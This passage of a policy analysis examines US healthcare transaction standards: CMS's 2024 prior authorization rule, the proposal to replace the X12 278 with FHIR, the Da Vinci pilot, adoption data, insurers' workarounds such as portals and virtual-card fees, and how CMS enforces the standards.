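CMS finalized its competing proposal in January 2024, 13 months after publishing it. It could move faster partly because it did not rely on HIPAA. CMS has separate powers over the public insurance programmes, including the power to add terms to its contracts with private insurers that offer Medicare coverage. The rule applies to those insurers, to Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program, and to plans sold on the federal insurance exchange. Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, a law firm's summary, lists employers' plans, plans on state-run exchanges and the original Medicare programme, which the government runs itself, as exclusions. The rule also excludes drugs.

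The CMS (2024) rule requires the insurers it covers to have an application programming interface (API) for prior authorization by January 1, 2027. This API lets a provider's software handle the whole request in FHIR, from the first query to the decision. Three further APIs give data to patients, providers and other insurers. The rule requires the basic FHIR standard but only recommends the three Da Vinci guides, which were still being tested. Because HIPAA still required the 278 transaction, CMS relaxed enforcement of that requirement for organisations that used FHIR alone.

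Unlike the HIPAA standards, the rule also regulates the decision process. Since the start of 2026, most of these insurers have had to decide ordinary requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, although they can sometimes take up to 14 days more. They must also give a specific reason for each denial and publish figures on their decisions.

Providers do not have to use the new interfaces, and many insurers will struggle to have them ready. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reported a WEDI survey in which only one insurer in ten was completely ready in the autumn of 2026. Nearly two-thirds were at least halfway finished, but 17% had not started. The work had cost more than expected for 62% of insurers and less than expected for none. *ONC invites orgs to test electronic prior authorization* (Vaidya, 2026) reported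 that, seven weeks before the deadline, federal agencies announced events at which insurers, providers and software companies could test their systems together.

### The proposal to replace the 278

In April 2026 HHS proposed to make FHIR the HIPAA standard for prior authorization. CMS (2026) says the change would apply to every insurer, clearinghouse and provider that exchanges these requests electronically, including employers' plans. Providers would also use FHIR instead of the X12 eligibility inquiry to check whether a treatment needs approval, but other eligibility checks would stay in X12.

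HHS chose another HL7 guide, Clinical Data Exchange (CDex), for attachments to authorization requests. CDex supports PDFs and other files as well as structured data. The Da Vinci Project's formal test did not include CDex. In December 2025, HHS asked standards bodies and industry groups whether it was mature enough, and several urged HHS to propose it. HHS did not propose operating rules for any of this because CMS believes the FHIR guides already contain the necessary detail.

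The choice of a single format went against advice from NCVHS. In July 2022 the committee had recommended that HHS let several standards coexist for the same transaction, so that some organisations could use FHIR while others kept X12, depending on their needs, and the industry could see how each performed. HHS agreed that different parts of healthcare may need different formats, as pharmacies do. It accepted transition periods but rejected permanent coexistence, because insurers and providers might have to support both formats, and Congress had wanted the standards to lower costs. HHS added that the committee gave its advice before the Da Vinci Project had reported its results.

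HHS has the stronger case. If half of Elm Street's insurers used FHIR and half used X12, the clinic would have to maintain both systems or pay a clearinghouse to translate. In the payoff example, each insurer could keep its preferred format and leave the clinic to pay for matching it. Coexistence is more useful as a temporary measure. HHS's evidence for FHIR, for example, came from an exception that let some organisations use it while everyone else was supposed to use the 278.

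The American Hospital Association wants a temporary period of this kind. In its comment letter on the proposal (AHA (2026)), it supported replacing the 278 but asked HHS to let providers choose between current processes and FHIR until FHIR became compulsory on January 1, 2029. The association worried that clearinghouses and the insurers outside the 2024 rule had not had the same time to prepare, and that if they were late, hospitals might go back to phone calls and faxes.

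Its other requests were mostly about who would bear the costs:

- HHS should watch for new fees from clearinghouses and other intermediaries.
- Insurers should get their evidence mainly through DTR questionnaires. Otherwise they might routinely demand CDex attachments as well, and hospitals would have to maintain two procedures.
- The PAS guide still borrows data elements from the 278. Hospitals should not need proprietary X12 materials to understand a standard that is meant to replace X12.
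- The existing eligibility inquiry should stay until FHIR has proved reliable on a large scale, because hospitals depend on it every day.
- CMS should require insurers to test their systems against the standard, and publish the results, where at present it only encourages testing.

The AHA also warned that an insurer could follow all three Da Vinci guides and still apply needlessly complicated or clinically inappropriate criteria, though hospitals have an interest in looser criteria.

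In the same month as the proposal, AHIP, the insurers' main trade association, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association announced that participating insurers would voluntarily standardize electronic authorization requests for most medical services, including MRI scans. The insurers will adopt the standards in stages from January 2027, according to Thornton (2026), in *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*. A voluntary scheme lets insurers set more of the terms, although the government's deadline for many insurers falls on the day adoption begins.

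HHS has finalized only a small part of the April proposal. The annual rule on Medicare's hospital payments, published in August 2026, adopted newer versions of the Da Vinci guides from October 1, according to ONC (2026), the federal office for health information technology. But WEDI's *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* (2026) still described the HIPAA change as a proposal, and HHS had not finalized it by the end of November. The 278 therefore remains the legal standard.

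The delay has already pushed the compliance date past the hospitals' timetable. HHS proposed that the rule take effect 60 days after publication and that organisations then have 24 months to comply, or 36 for small insurers. Even if HHS published the final rule in December 2026, most organisations would not have to use FHIR until February 2029.

### Consent and delay

Consensus caused only part of the delay over attachments. In 2005 and 2012 the formats were not ready, and a faster procedure might only have forced everyone to buy bad software. But after the unanimous testimony of 2016, HHS took more than six years to publish a proposal and another three to finalize half of it. The delay before the proposal looks more like the result of slow government than of a struggle between insurers and providers.

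The 2024 rule shows that a regulator can go faster. CMS will have taken about four years from proposal to deadline, but it used its power as a purchaser and required only insurers to build systems. It also took its formats from HL7, where insurers, providers and software companies had already been working on them together. The WEDI survey suggests that setting a deadline does not guarantee a working system.

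The slower process won broad agreement. Insurers and providers both asked for the attachment standard, commenters generally supported the version for claims, and hospitals now back the replacement of the 278. Reaching agreement meant leaving out what the two sides could not agree on, such as how much evidence an insurer may demand. Consensus rule-making can persuade opponents to accept a common format, but in American healthcare it has taken decades.

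## Which standards were used and which were not

Insurers and providers now exchange almost all claims in the standard electronic format, but fewer than half of authorization requests. These figures come from the CAQH Index, an annual industry survey. More than 600 providers and insurers answered the latest one (CAQH, 2025), and those insurers cover 63% of insured Americans.

| Medical transactions sent fully electronically | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
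|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Eligibility inquiries | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Coordination of benefits (for patients with two insurers) | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Remittance advice | 88% | 89% | 87% |
| Claim status inquiries | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| Claim payments | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| Prior authorization requests | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| Attachments | 29% | 32% | 24% |

The attachments standard is little used because it does not become compulsory until 2028. The share of attachments exchanged electronically fell in the latest edition, probably because the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare led staff to go back to exchanging supporting documents by hand.

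The 278, the standard for authorization requests, is used less than the format for claims, even though HHS adopted both in 2000. Its use has grown from 21% in the 2020 edition, according to slides from CAQH (2025), but at that pace it would not catch up with claims until about 2040.

CMS describes the 35% in the 2024 edition as the share of insurers that have adopted the 278. It looks more like a share of requests, since X12's *Prior Authorization Automation Requires More Than Just a New Interface* cites 95 million fully electronic requests out of 272 million that year. Another 43% went through insurers' web portals, and 22% went by phone, fax or email.

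According to the volumes X12 gives for the 2025 edition, fully electronic requests rose by 7 million and portal requests by 3 million, while manual requests fell by 10 million. Use of the 278 is slowly catching up with use of the portals, and both are replacing phone calls and faxes.

### Why so few requests use the 278

CAQH (2026) estimates that providers would save 15 minutes per request by using the format instead of fax, email or mail, and that the industry could still save $461 million. Something other than a lack of potential savings must therefore be limiting the format's use.

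One possible explanation is the lack of an attachment standard, which two federal advisory committees identified as part of the cause. Claims also lacked one and still reached 98%, but an insurer can often settle a claim from its codes, whereas authorization requests typically need clinical data, according to the HL7 Da Vinci Project's *HIPAA Exception Report* (2024). The missing standard can't be the whole explanation, though, because use of the 278 nearly doubled in five years without it.

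A joint task force of the same two committees also blamed the 278 itself, which it found too inflexible and not specific enough. Part of that complaint is about insurers, whose requirements differ. Among the codes that need approval from at least one of four large insurers, only 3% need it from all four. Even when two insurers both require approval for an MRI, they may want different evidence.

X12 argues that a new format won't fix this, because "a different syntax does not automatically resolve uncertainty" about what an insurer requires. X12 is defending its own product, but the 3% figure supports its argument. FHIR questionnaires deliver each insurer's questions to the provider's software, which helps the provider cope with the variation between insurers but doesn't reduce it.

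The Da Vinci Project had once planned to go further by having the insurer send its rules to the provider's software, which would check the patient's record and issue the approval itself, without sending any clinical data to the insurer. The project never tested this, and its report suggested it would be impractical because the insurer would have to encode and hand over all its rules for a service, and could not use its own more complex information when deciding.

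CMS adds that providers and insurers have generally sent X12 messages in batches and received replies later, while FHIR works in real time. This is the weakest of the explanations, because eligibility inquiries also use X12 and 96% of them are fully electronic. The 278 can run in real time too, but HHS never adopted operating rules for authorization as it did for eligibility inquiries, so insurers had less reason to build a fast service.

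Portals are a more convincing explanation. They now carry 46% of requests, more than the 278 does. An insurer can use a portal to get around the standard, but even a well-meaning insurer might prefer one because it can add features without waiting for X12 and HHS. The extra work falls on the provider's staff, who have to log in to a different website for each insurer and retype information that is already in the patient's chart.

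Insurers may also benefit from delay. The Da Vinci Project says a substantial number of patients do not follow up on recommended treatment if approval comes late, and the insurer does not pay for treatment they never receive. Sausser and Rayasam (2026) report in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* that dozens of insurers promised in 2025 to improve prior authorization, but some declined to sign an update less than a year later.

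A motive to delay does not prove that insurers do so, though, and they might decline a pledge for many reasons. Each round of a request also costs the insurer $40–50. HIPAA forbids insurers to refuse the 278, but an insurer that wants to delay can accept the message and then respond slowly.

However, use can stay low even when nobody wants delay, if insurers gain too little from speed to spend money on it. CAQH's *FHIR + Interoperability Chartbook Module* (2025) asked medical insurers to rank their priorities for exchanging data. Compliance with federal rules came first for 57%, and automating work such as prior authorization for 7%. The sample was tiny (the percentages fit 14 insurers, so 7% is one company), but the rankings suggest that most of them were building these systems because they had to.

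### The Da Vinci test

CMS relies heavily on the Da Vinci Project's test in its case for replacing the 278 with FHIR. The exception that CMS (2021) approved allowed testing until April 2024, but only two organisations took part, the insurer Regence BlueCross BlueShield of Oregon (part of Cambia Health Solutions) and the provider MultiCare Connected Care. The project blamed the low turnout on the difficulty of setting up test environments and on the formal agreements that each pair of participants had to sign.

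MultiCare installed an app, written by Cambia, in its electronic health record system. Staff used it to check whether a treatment needed approval, see what evidence Cambia wanted and submit the request. The project compared this process with sending requests through portals connected to the 278.

| Result | Portal and 278 | FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered "no approval needed" | 77% | 83% |
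| Those queries answered within 20 seconds | 98% | 99% |
| Submitted requests answered within 20 seconds | 95% | 95% |
| Requests fully approved | 46% | 71% |
| Requests voided | 45% | 20% |
| Requests denied | 8% | 8% |
| Automatic approval, endometrial ablation (an operation on the uterus) | 47% | 85% |
| Automatic approval, a type of radiation therapy | 50% | 28% |

The drop in voided requests is the most impressive result, but the project cautions that its FHIR figures come from limited data from one provider over a limited period.

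The finding that 84% of queries needed no approval (83% in the detailed results) is weak evidence of FHIR's effect, because Cambia's portal gave the same answer 77% of the time. The project notes that the answer depends on the insurer's medical policy, so the channel should make little difference. Yet it also credits FHIR with cutting the number of requests by 84%. FHIR did make checking more convenient, because a doctor could get the answer in the patient's chart without logging in to a portal.

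The size of the time saving also depends on the baseline. MultiCare's staff went from 3–5 requests an hour to 10–12, or from 12–20 minutes per request to 5–6. That is a saving of at least half, but the old process was not necessarily a fully electronic 278. CMS instead compared MultiCare's new time with the 10 minutes that providers in CAQH's survey reported for a fully electronic 278, and put the saving at 40–60% (the arithmetic gives 40–50%). However, those providers were different organisations estimating their own times.

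Automatic approval of radiation therapy worked less well through FHIR than through the portal. Some of the evidence was in MultiCare's separate cancer-care system, which the app could not reach, and nobody had told the staff to upload it by hand. The quickest quarter of approvals took up to a minute through the portal and up to a day through FHIR, although FHIR was much faster for the slowest cases. Many other hospitals probably keep records in several systems and could run into the same problem.

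The software also failed an automated check of whether it followed the PAS guide for submitting requests. The project concluded that both the software and the test scripts needed more work, but it did not plan to fix the scripts because a newer version of the guide was already out. Cambia had built its system to version 1.0, while HHS has proposed to adopt version 2.2.1. The test is therefore better evidence for the general approach than for the version HHS wants to require.

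Supporters of FHIR ran the test. Anna Taylor signed the report as chair of the Da Vinci steering committee while working as an executive at MultiCare. The project did publish the results that made FHIR look bad, which is some reason to trust the others. But the test can only show that the standard works for people who want it to work. Cambia wrote the app and helped MultiCare use it. An insurer that cared less about speed could follow the same guides with vaguer questions, fewer automatic approvals and slower reviews, and the test doesn't show how common that would be.

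The costs were also lopsided. Cambia spent about $135,000 building its side, even though it could reuse parts of its older systems, and expected to spend up to $200,000 a year running it. MultiCare spent less than $5,000. Cambia presumably saved some staff time through automatic approvals, but the project measured time savings only for MultiCare.

### Readiness for January 2027

In WEDI's autumn survey, only one insurer in ten was completely ready for the January 2027 deadline. CMS had estimated that the 2024 rule would cost insurers $182 million in the first year and up to $1.6 billion over a decade, according to TechTarget.

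It is hard to tell how fast insurers are catching up. In WEDI's earlier surveys, the share that had not started fell from 42% in early 2025 to 33% that October and 10% in February 2026, according to Becker's *Where do healthcare leaders stand with APIs*. The rise to 17% by autumn is probably due to different insurers answering, not to insurers undoing their work. The February survey had only 86 responses, about 45 of them from insurers and four from providers.

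Providers are further behind, although the rule does not require them to build anything. TechTarget reports that fewer than a tenth had fully implemented the interfaces, a fifth had not started and 7% did not intend to. Nearly three-quarters still thought it very or extremely important that insurers implement them.

In CAQH's survey from the summer of 2025, about 9% of providers were developing a FHIR system for authorization. The reported figure of about 20% overstates progress because it excludes more than 100 providers that had not begun or did not know. Nearly half of providers named a lack of FHIR expertise as one of their main obstacles.

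In the same survey, insurers expected on average to handle 60% of their authorization requests through FHIR in 2027 and 72% in 2028, while providers expected 33% and 41%. The providers' figures are probably more realistic, since an insurer's new system can't handle many requests until providers connect to it.

To encourage providers to take part, CMS announced in May 2026 that 29 "early adopters" had agreed to work on building electronic authorization into their systems (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic, Oracle and Cleveland Clinic among companies to joining CMS prior authorization*). In August, less than five months before the deadline, the electronic health record company Epic announced the first health systems to use its interface for authorization, and there were only four (Hughes, 2026, *Epic debuts instant prior authorization checks at 4 health systems*).

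The government's testing programme came later still. *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints* (Pennic, 2026) describes a shared test environment, run by the Drummond Group, that covers all three Da Vinci guides. Participation is voluntary (Landi, 2026, *ONC, CMS move electronic prior authorization into real-world testing*). A ten-week round that began on November 12, the day of Pennic's article, would end on January 21, almost three weeks after the deadline.

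### Where a mandate works best

HHS adopted the claim format and the 278, the format for prior authorization requests, in the same year and under the same law. An electronic claim helps the provider get paid sooner and saves the insurer the cost of handling paper. An eligibility inquiry saves both sides from dealing with a claim for someone who isn't covered. With prior authorization, the provider and the patient want a quick answer, but the insurer may gain little from giving one and may even save money by being slow.

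Authorization is also harder to automate, and insurers' criteria vary widely, so incentives don't explain all of the difference between 98% and 40%. But the law already required insurers to accept the 278, and most requests still went through other channels. This suggests that, for other opposed parties, requiring a common format works best where both sides gain from speed. If only one side gains, the other can comply by accepting the messages and still have little reason to answer them quickly.

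## Following the format while avoiding its purpose

An insurer can accept authorization requests in the standard format and still answer them slowly. Insurers have also added their own demands to the standard messages, or moved the exchange to a channel the standard doesn't cover. Providers, too, can waste an insurer's time with messages that pass every format check. Some of this is deliberate, and some happens because old software is expensive to change.

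Most of the evidence concerns insurers, partly because complaints from clinics make up a large part of the public record. A clinic whose remittance advice arrives late has to complain to CMS or its trade association, whereas an insurer can reject a duplicate claim with its own software.

### Companion guides and extra data

X12's implementation guide for claims is the same for everyone, but many insurers publish a companion guide to go with it. A companion guide can legitimately explain how to connect to the insurer's system and when the insurer needs the "situational" fields, which the standard requires only in certain circumstances. It should not make an optional field compulsory for every claim or give a field a new meaning, because Elm Street's software would then need separate rules for each insurer, which the standard was supposed to prevent.

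HHS tried to discourage this in 2009. Jones's *Companion Guides* quotes its warning that a transaction will not comply with the law if the companion guide contradicts the implementation guide. The regulations in the eCFR also forbid trading partners from agreeing to use codes that the standard marks "not used". But an insurer may not need the provider's agreement. *The Myth of the Trading Partner Agreement*, an article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, argues that insurers set these terms as policy and do not negotiate them. A clinic that wants prompt payment will usually accept them.

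Some insurers ask for data that is not in the standard claim. This practice was among the most common complaints in CMS's *CY 2025 Complaint Enforcement/Compliance Review Analysis Report*, and it led to wrongful denials and late payments. CMS says insurers may not require the extra data.

Insurers can sometimes defend such demands, because they sell different products in different states and the regulations make exceptions for other laws and for fraud control. In X12's *State Regs. Contradict Guide*, someone asked what to do about trading partners who claim that state rules override the federal standard. X12 replied that HHS would have to decide. Meanwhile, the clinic must supply the data or risk a denial. But a claim about state law is fairly easy to check, because the insurer can name the law and other insurers in the state should be asking for the same data.

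### Late remittances, portals and vague codes

If the 835 remittance advice is late, Elm Street can't assign the money it has received to patients' accounts and doesn't know which claims were denied. Providers complained to CMS in 2025 about late remittances, and about insurers that sent paper or told them to log in to a portal instead.

A free portal that shows more detail than the 835 helps a person with one question about one claim, but a clinic with thousands of claims has to do the same retyping as with an authorization portal. The Medical Group Management Association (MGMA), which represents practice managers, made this complaint in a letter described in The HIPAA Journal's *CMS Urged to Aggressively Enforce Compliance with HIPAA Administrative Simplifications*. The insurer avoids the cost of repairing its 835 system, and it may also keep money if the clinic discovers a denial too late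 to contest it.

A remittance can also arrive on time but be nearly useless. Adjustment code 16, for instance, means that the claim lacks information or contains a billing error. A second code, the remark code, is supposed to narrow this down, but Northfield could choose one that means "missing documentation" instead of the much more helpful "missing medical record for this service". Elm Street may then have to phone Northfield to find out what to send.

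Operating rules limit the combinations of codes that insurers can use in four common situations. According to CMS's *HIPAA Administrative Simplification Operating Rules* (2017), insurers may use their own combinations in other situations if these don't conflict with the rules. The limits suggest that inconsistent codes were a recognised problem, but they are not evidence that insurers chose vague codes on purpose, since an old claims system that stores only a general reason for each denial would also produce vague codes.

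### What providers can do

Suppose Elm Street hears nothing about Dana Reyes's claim for two weeks and sends it again. A code in the 837 shows whether a claim is an original, a replacement or a cancellation. If the clinic marks the second copy as an original, both copies pass the format checks. Northfield's duplicate check should catch the second copy, but if the clinic has changed a detail, Northfield might pay twice. When the check works, the clinic gains little and both sides have another denial to deal with.

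Status inquiries are even easier to send. If the clinic's software asks about 500 unpaid claims every day, Northfield receives 15,000 inquiries in 30 days, and the clinic learns of each decision slightly sooner. Northfield can't refuse to answer the inquiries because they are standard transactions.

A clinic can also send an authorization request without the supporting notes and leave the insurer to ask for them. If Northfield approves the scan anyway, the clinic saves some work. Where the 2024 rule applies, a bare request might also start the insurer's seven-day clock. But each extra round costs the provider money too, so this is a poor strategy unless it often succeeds.

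The Da Vinci Project's test suggests that some of this is not deliberate. Far fewer of MultiCare's authorization requests ended up void once staff could see the insurer's requirements through FHIR. MultiCare's financial interests had not changed, so the number probably fell because staff were less confused, not because MultiCare had changed its strategy.

Each side's bad habits can also encourage the other's. A clinic that gets its remittances late can't tell whether a claim is lost, so it asks about the claim again or resubmits it. The insurer then has more messages to process and may fall further behind.

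### Paying to be paid

The best-documented way around a standard is to pay by virtual credit card, a single-use card number for a fixed amount that an insurer sends to a provider by mail, fax or email. The provider's staff type the number into a card terminal, and the provider pays the card fee. MGMA's *Reinstatement of Electronic Payments Guidance on the CMS Website* (2018) put the typical fee at 3–5% of the payment. A standard electronic transfer costs the provider a bank fee of about 34 cents, whatever the amount.

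The HIPAA payment standard covers only transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that US banks use for direct deposits. Cards use other networks, so CMS concluded in 2017 that the standard did not apply to them. An insurer must still pay by ACH if a provider insists on it. But many insurers pay through outside processors, some of which charge a percentage fee for ACH transfers too. MGMA reported that providers who refused this fee were typically offered only a virtual card instead.

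If Northfield sends its $336 for Reyes's scan by virtual card, with a fee of 5% plus 10 cents, Elm Street keeps $319.10. The 835 would still show a payment of $336 and its arithmetic would balance, so software that checks the message would find no error.

To see how the fees add up over a year, suppose Elm Street receives $3 million from insurers in 6,000 payments. The card fee below follows an example from the American Medical Association (AMA).

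| Method | Calculation | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transfer | 6,000 × $0.34 | $2,040 |
| Transfer with a 2.5% processor fee | $2,040 + 2.5% of $3 million | $77,040 |
| Virtual card | 5% of $3 million + 6,000 × $0.10 | $150,600 |

If the clinic keeps 10% of this revenue as profit, the processor's $75,000 fee takes a quarter of that profit. The fee comes to $12.50 per payment. Processors say they earn it by matching payments to remittances and by letting doctors deal with one company for hundreds of insurers, but with staff who cost $30 an hour, the service would have to save 25 minutes on every payment to be worth the price. Charging a percentage is also hard to justify, because matching a $5,000 deposit takes no more work than matching a $50 one.

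Insurers often share in the proceeds. ProPublica's *The Hidden Fee Costing Doctors Millions Every Year* quotes marketing material in which the processor VPay tells insurers they can "make money on every virtual card transaction". The clearinghouse Change Healthcare said in a brochure that it had automatically enrolled 100,000 doctors and hospitals in a card programme and shared about $8 million a year with the insurer. UnitedHealth, which owns both companies, told ProPublica that their services speed up payment and reduce paperwork.

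Fraud control is another defence of virtual cards. According to Health Data Management's *WEDI submits letter to CMS on virtual credit card concerns*, WEDI told CMS that the cards reduce some kinds of fraud but cause problems for providers outside an insurer's network. Fraud reduction is a better argument against paper checks than against ACH transfers. Nacha (2026), which runs the ACH network and has an interest in promoting it, cites a survey in which 63% of respondents had experienced actual or attempted check fraud in 2024.

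The share of providers who pay these fees is uncertain. In MGMA's 2018 poll, 29% of practices received payments through an outside processor and 58% of those paid a fee, or about one practice in six overall. ProPublica cites a 2021 survey in which almost 60% of respondents had to pay for electronic payment at least some of the time. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the fees spread. Despite the fees, ACH payments have kept growing and reached $2.94 trillion in 2025 by Nacha's count.

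### The fight over the fees

In August 2017 CMS posted a notice that insurers could not charge providers for standard transfers. The American Hospital Association reported this on August 14 in *CMS issues guidance on virtual credit cards, transaction fees* (2017). CMS took the notice down the same day because the payment processor Zelis objected. Alex Shteynshlyuger, a urologist in New York, later obtained CMS's internal emails through public records requests and gave them to ProPublica.

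Zelis's lobbyist, Matthew Albright, had drafted the government's 2012 rule on electronic transfers while working at CMS. The dispute was over how to read a regulation from 2000, which limits fees to the normal telecommunications cost of sending a message "directly". Albright argued that the limit applied to insurers dealing directly with doctors, not to a processor between them. This did not persuade CMS at first. In a new version posted in September, it still told insurers and their processors not to charge communications fees for transfers.

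In January 2018 Zelis's lawyers threatened to sue, arguing that the notice amounted to a new rule, which CMS could make only through formal rule-making. CMS removed the notice the next month. In 2022 it issued new guidance, which Moore (2022) summarised for family doctors in *More information from CMS on health plans charging fees for electronic payments*. Under this guidance, HIPAA did not prohibit fees for electronic transfers, but insurers still had to provide an ACH transfer to any provider who asked for one.

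CMS told ProPublica that it has no authority to "price fix" or to ban fees outright, although it can stop insurers from discouraging the use of a standard. It may be right about the law, since Congress gave it power over formats but not prices. But the 2000 regulation does limit some fees, and a 2.5% charge on a standard transfer looks a lot like a way to discourage use of the standard. CMS dropped its earlier reading under threat of a lawsuit, so no court decided the question.

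The agency did get a concession in return for narrowing its position. It said the insurers it had received complaints about now offered a standard transfer without paid extras, either directly or through their processors. The remaining dispute is partly about how hard that option is to use. In *Oppose the Legal Position that Virtual Credit Cards are a Legal Method*, Shteynshlyuger (2026) alleges that doctors must fill in the same form 700 times, once for each plan a processor serves, or pay 2.5%. According to the AMA's *Report of the Private Practice Physicians Section Reference Committee* (2026), the committee backed the complaint about duplicate forms but referred the claims about the cards' legality for further study.

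At ten minutes each, 700 forms would take about 117 hours, or $3,500 of staff time. Elm Street should fill them in to avoid a $75,000 fee, provided insurers keep honoring its choice. Doctors told ProPublica that insurers often resumed electronic payments with fees after the doctors had asked for checks.

### Telling obstruction from inertia

A single late remittance looks the same whether the insurer planned the delay or has an old computer system. A pattern across many messages is more informative. Old software should delay reports of payments and denials alike, so it wouldn't explain why an insurer reports payments promptly and denials late.

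Asking who gains also helps distinguish carelessness from deliberate avoidance. In its 2025 reviews, CMS found insurers leaving the provider's national identifier out of remittances. This looks like carelessness, because although the omission can delay payments, it also creates reconciliation work, and an insurer that wanted to obstruct providers would have better ways to do it. Virtual cards are different because the insurer may receive a share of the fee.

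The card programmes are also much easier to enter than to leave. Change could enrol 100,000 providers automatically, while MGMA's members reported that replacing a card payment with a check or transfer could take 60 days or more. Some insurers and processors sent card numbers without contact details for opting out. Others would not let a group practice enrol all its physicians for standard transfers at once. High costs can't easily explain why the industry automates enrolment in card payments but not the switch to standard transfers.

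After Shteynshlyuger's 80th complaint to CMS, a Zelis representative offered help with free transfers, but only from one of the more than 700 insurers and other payers that Zelis served. A company fixing a technical fault would normally fix it for everyone.

Similar tests work for providers. A clinic that resends a claim long after the usual reply time is probably confused or worried. One that resends it on the second day, or changes a detail each time so that the duplicate check misses it, is more likely to be exploiting the system. If clearer instructions eliminate most of the bad messages, as they seem to have done at MultiCare, confusion was the main cause.

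By these tests, much of the card business looks deliberate, and the missing identifiers look like inertia. Late remittances and extra data demands could be either. Inertia can also benefit an insurer, which may not plan to delay payments but may have little reason to rush a fix that mainly helps providers.

### Where the friction goes

The payment standard didn't create virtual cards. American Medical News (2013) reported card fees of up to 5% in August 2013, several months before the standard took effect. But because the standard covered only ACH transfers, insurers could still use virtual cards, which were more profitable for them. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have banned fees on standard transfers, but ProPublica noted that it did not address virtual cards, which cost providers more. The bill got no further than a subcommittee, according to Congress Docket's *No Fees for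 EFTs Act* (2023).

New York's law, in force since June 2026, is broader. Before an insurer uses a card or any transfer with a fee, it must disclose the fee, offer a free alternative and get the provider's consent. It must also make its payment processor follow the same rules. But the text published by the state's dental association (NYSDA, 2025) defines a provider as a licensed professional or group with a contract in the insurer's network, so it appears not to protect hospitals or out-of-network doctors. The state planned amendments for 2026.

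The same thing happened with authorization requests. The law required insurers to accept the 278, but the largest share of requests went through portals. When a rule covers only one channel, the friction tends to move to others. Rules for other opposing parties would probably work better if they protected the result, such as full payment with a usable explanation, whichever channel the parties choose.

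## Compliance checks, penalties and public reporting

CMS can fine an insurer up to $2.2 million a year for violating a single HIPAA transaction rule, but as of August 2021 it had never fined anyone. It relies instead on testing software, complaints and corrective action plans. The government has also made insurers publish figures on their authorization decisions and encouraged them to make voluntary promises.

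### Testing a message

Software can check most of a message's format. CMS offers a free Administrative Simplification Enforcement and Testing Tool (ASETT). Elm Street could upload one of Northfield's remittances and look for errors without filing a complaint. According to CMS's *How to Test a Transaction*, the tool handles X12 and pharmacy messages, but it doesn't check whether a diagnosis or procedure code is valid. It only flags codes that are the wrong length or in the wrong place, so an invented five-digit procedure code would pass.

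WEDI's guidelines go further. CMS's *What You Need To Know About Testing* (2003) lists their seven levels, to which the table adds examples.

| Level | What it tests | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Integrity | Basic X12 syntax | A segment without its closing tilde |
| 2. Requirement | The HIPAA implementation guide | A required field left empty |
| 3. Balancing | Totals | Charges of $1,400 and $250 that add up to $1,560 |
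| 4. Situation | Fields that depend on other fields | A car accident claim that omits the state |
| 5. Code set | Codes from outside lists | A procedure code that doesn't exist |
| 6. Specialty | Rules for particular kinds of care | An ambulance claim with no pick-up address |
| 7. Trading partner | Whether the two systems work together | A file that the insurer's system can't open |

Insurers use these tests to screen incoming claims. Illinois HFS, the state's Medicaid agency, enforces the first four levels and may reject every claim in a transaction because of one syntax error. MassHealth, the Massachusetts Medicaid programme, has new providers send 10 to 15 test transactions (50 for a clearinghouse) and passes the sender once 80% of its test claims succeed.

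Providers therefore have a strong reason to get the format right, because an insurer won't pay a claim that its software has rejected. But if Northfield sends a faulty remittance, Elm Street needs the information too much to reject the remittance, so it can only complain. A late remittance can also pass all seven levels, which test the content of a message and not when it arrives.

### From complaint to corrective action

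Anyone can complain to CMS's National Standards Group. According to CMS's *Enforcement and Compliance FAQs*, the group first decides whether the complaint describes an apparent violation. If so, it notifies the insurer, which can dispute the allegation, show that it complied or submit a corrective action plan. CMS may impose a fine if the insurer doesn't fix the problem.

Corrections take a few weeks to a few months, according to CMS's *Administrative Simplification Enforcement Webinar Questions and Answers* (2021). When the two sides disagree about what a format requires, CMS asks X12 to interpret it. In 2021 CMS shared the answer only with the parties to the complaint, so another clinic with the same problem might have had to go through the same process.

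In 2025 the most common complaints to CMS included late remittances, demands for extra data and refusals to conduct the standard eligibility inquiry. CMS received only 140 complaints in total, or about one for every 490 million transactions, based on the volume in CAQH's latest survey.

This doesn't mean that nearly everyone complies. MGMA's *Letter on HIPAA Complaint Form* (2018) argued that practices stay silent because they fear insurers will punish them. Practices also may not know whom to accuse, because the software vendor, the clearinghouse and the insurer blame each other. Complainants can ask CMS to withhold their names from the insurer, but Northfield might still recognise Elm Street from the claims in dispute.

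Many people who complain raise problems that this process doesn't cover. When a participant in the 2021 webinar asked why 85% of complaints were invalid, CMS replied that many were about matters such as payment or coverage disputes, not the transaction standards.

CMS also looks for violations itself through random compliance reviews, which began in April 2019 with nine insurers and clearinghouses, according to CMS's *Compliance Review Program*. The 2025 reviews found identifiers missing from authorization messages and remittances, and eligibility replies that didn't follow the standard format. Late remittances were the most common complaint but not among the main review findings, perhaps because reviewers examine a sample of messages, while providers notice when one hasn't arrived. CMS probably needs both reviews and complaints to find violations.

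### Fines on paper

Fines depend on how much the organisation was at fault. Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) lists the current amounts. Annual caps limit the total fines for violations of the same provision. In 2019 HHS announced that it would use lower caps for most violations, but it has never written them into the regulations.

| Degree of fault | Fine per violation | Annual cap in the regulations | Annual cap announced in 2019, before inflation |
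|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know | $145–73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461–73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602–73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011–2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

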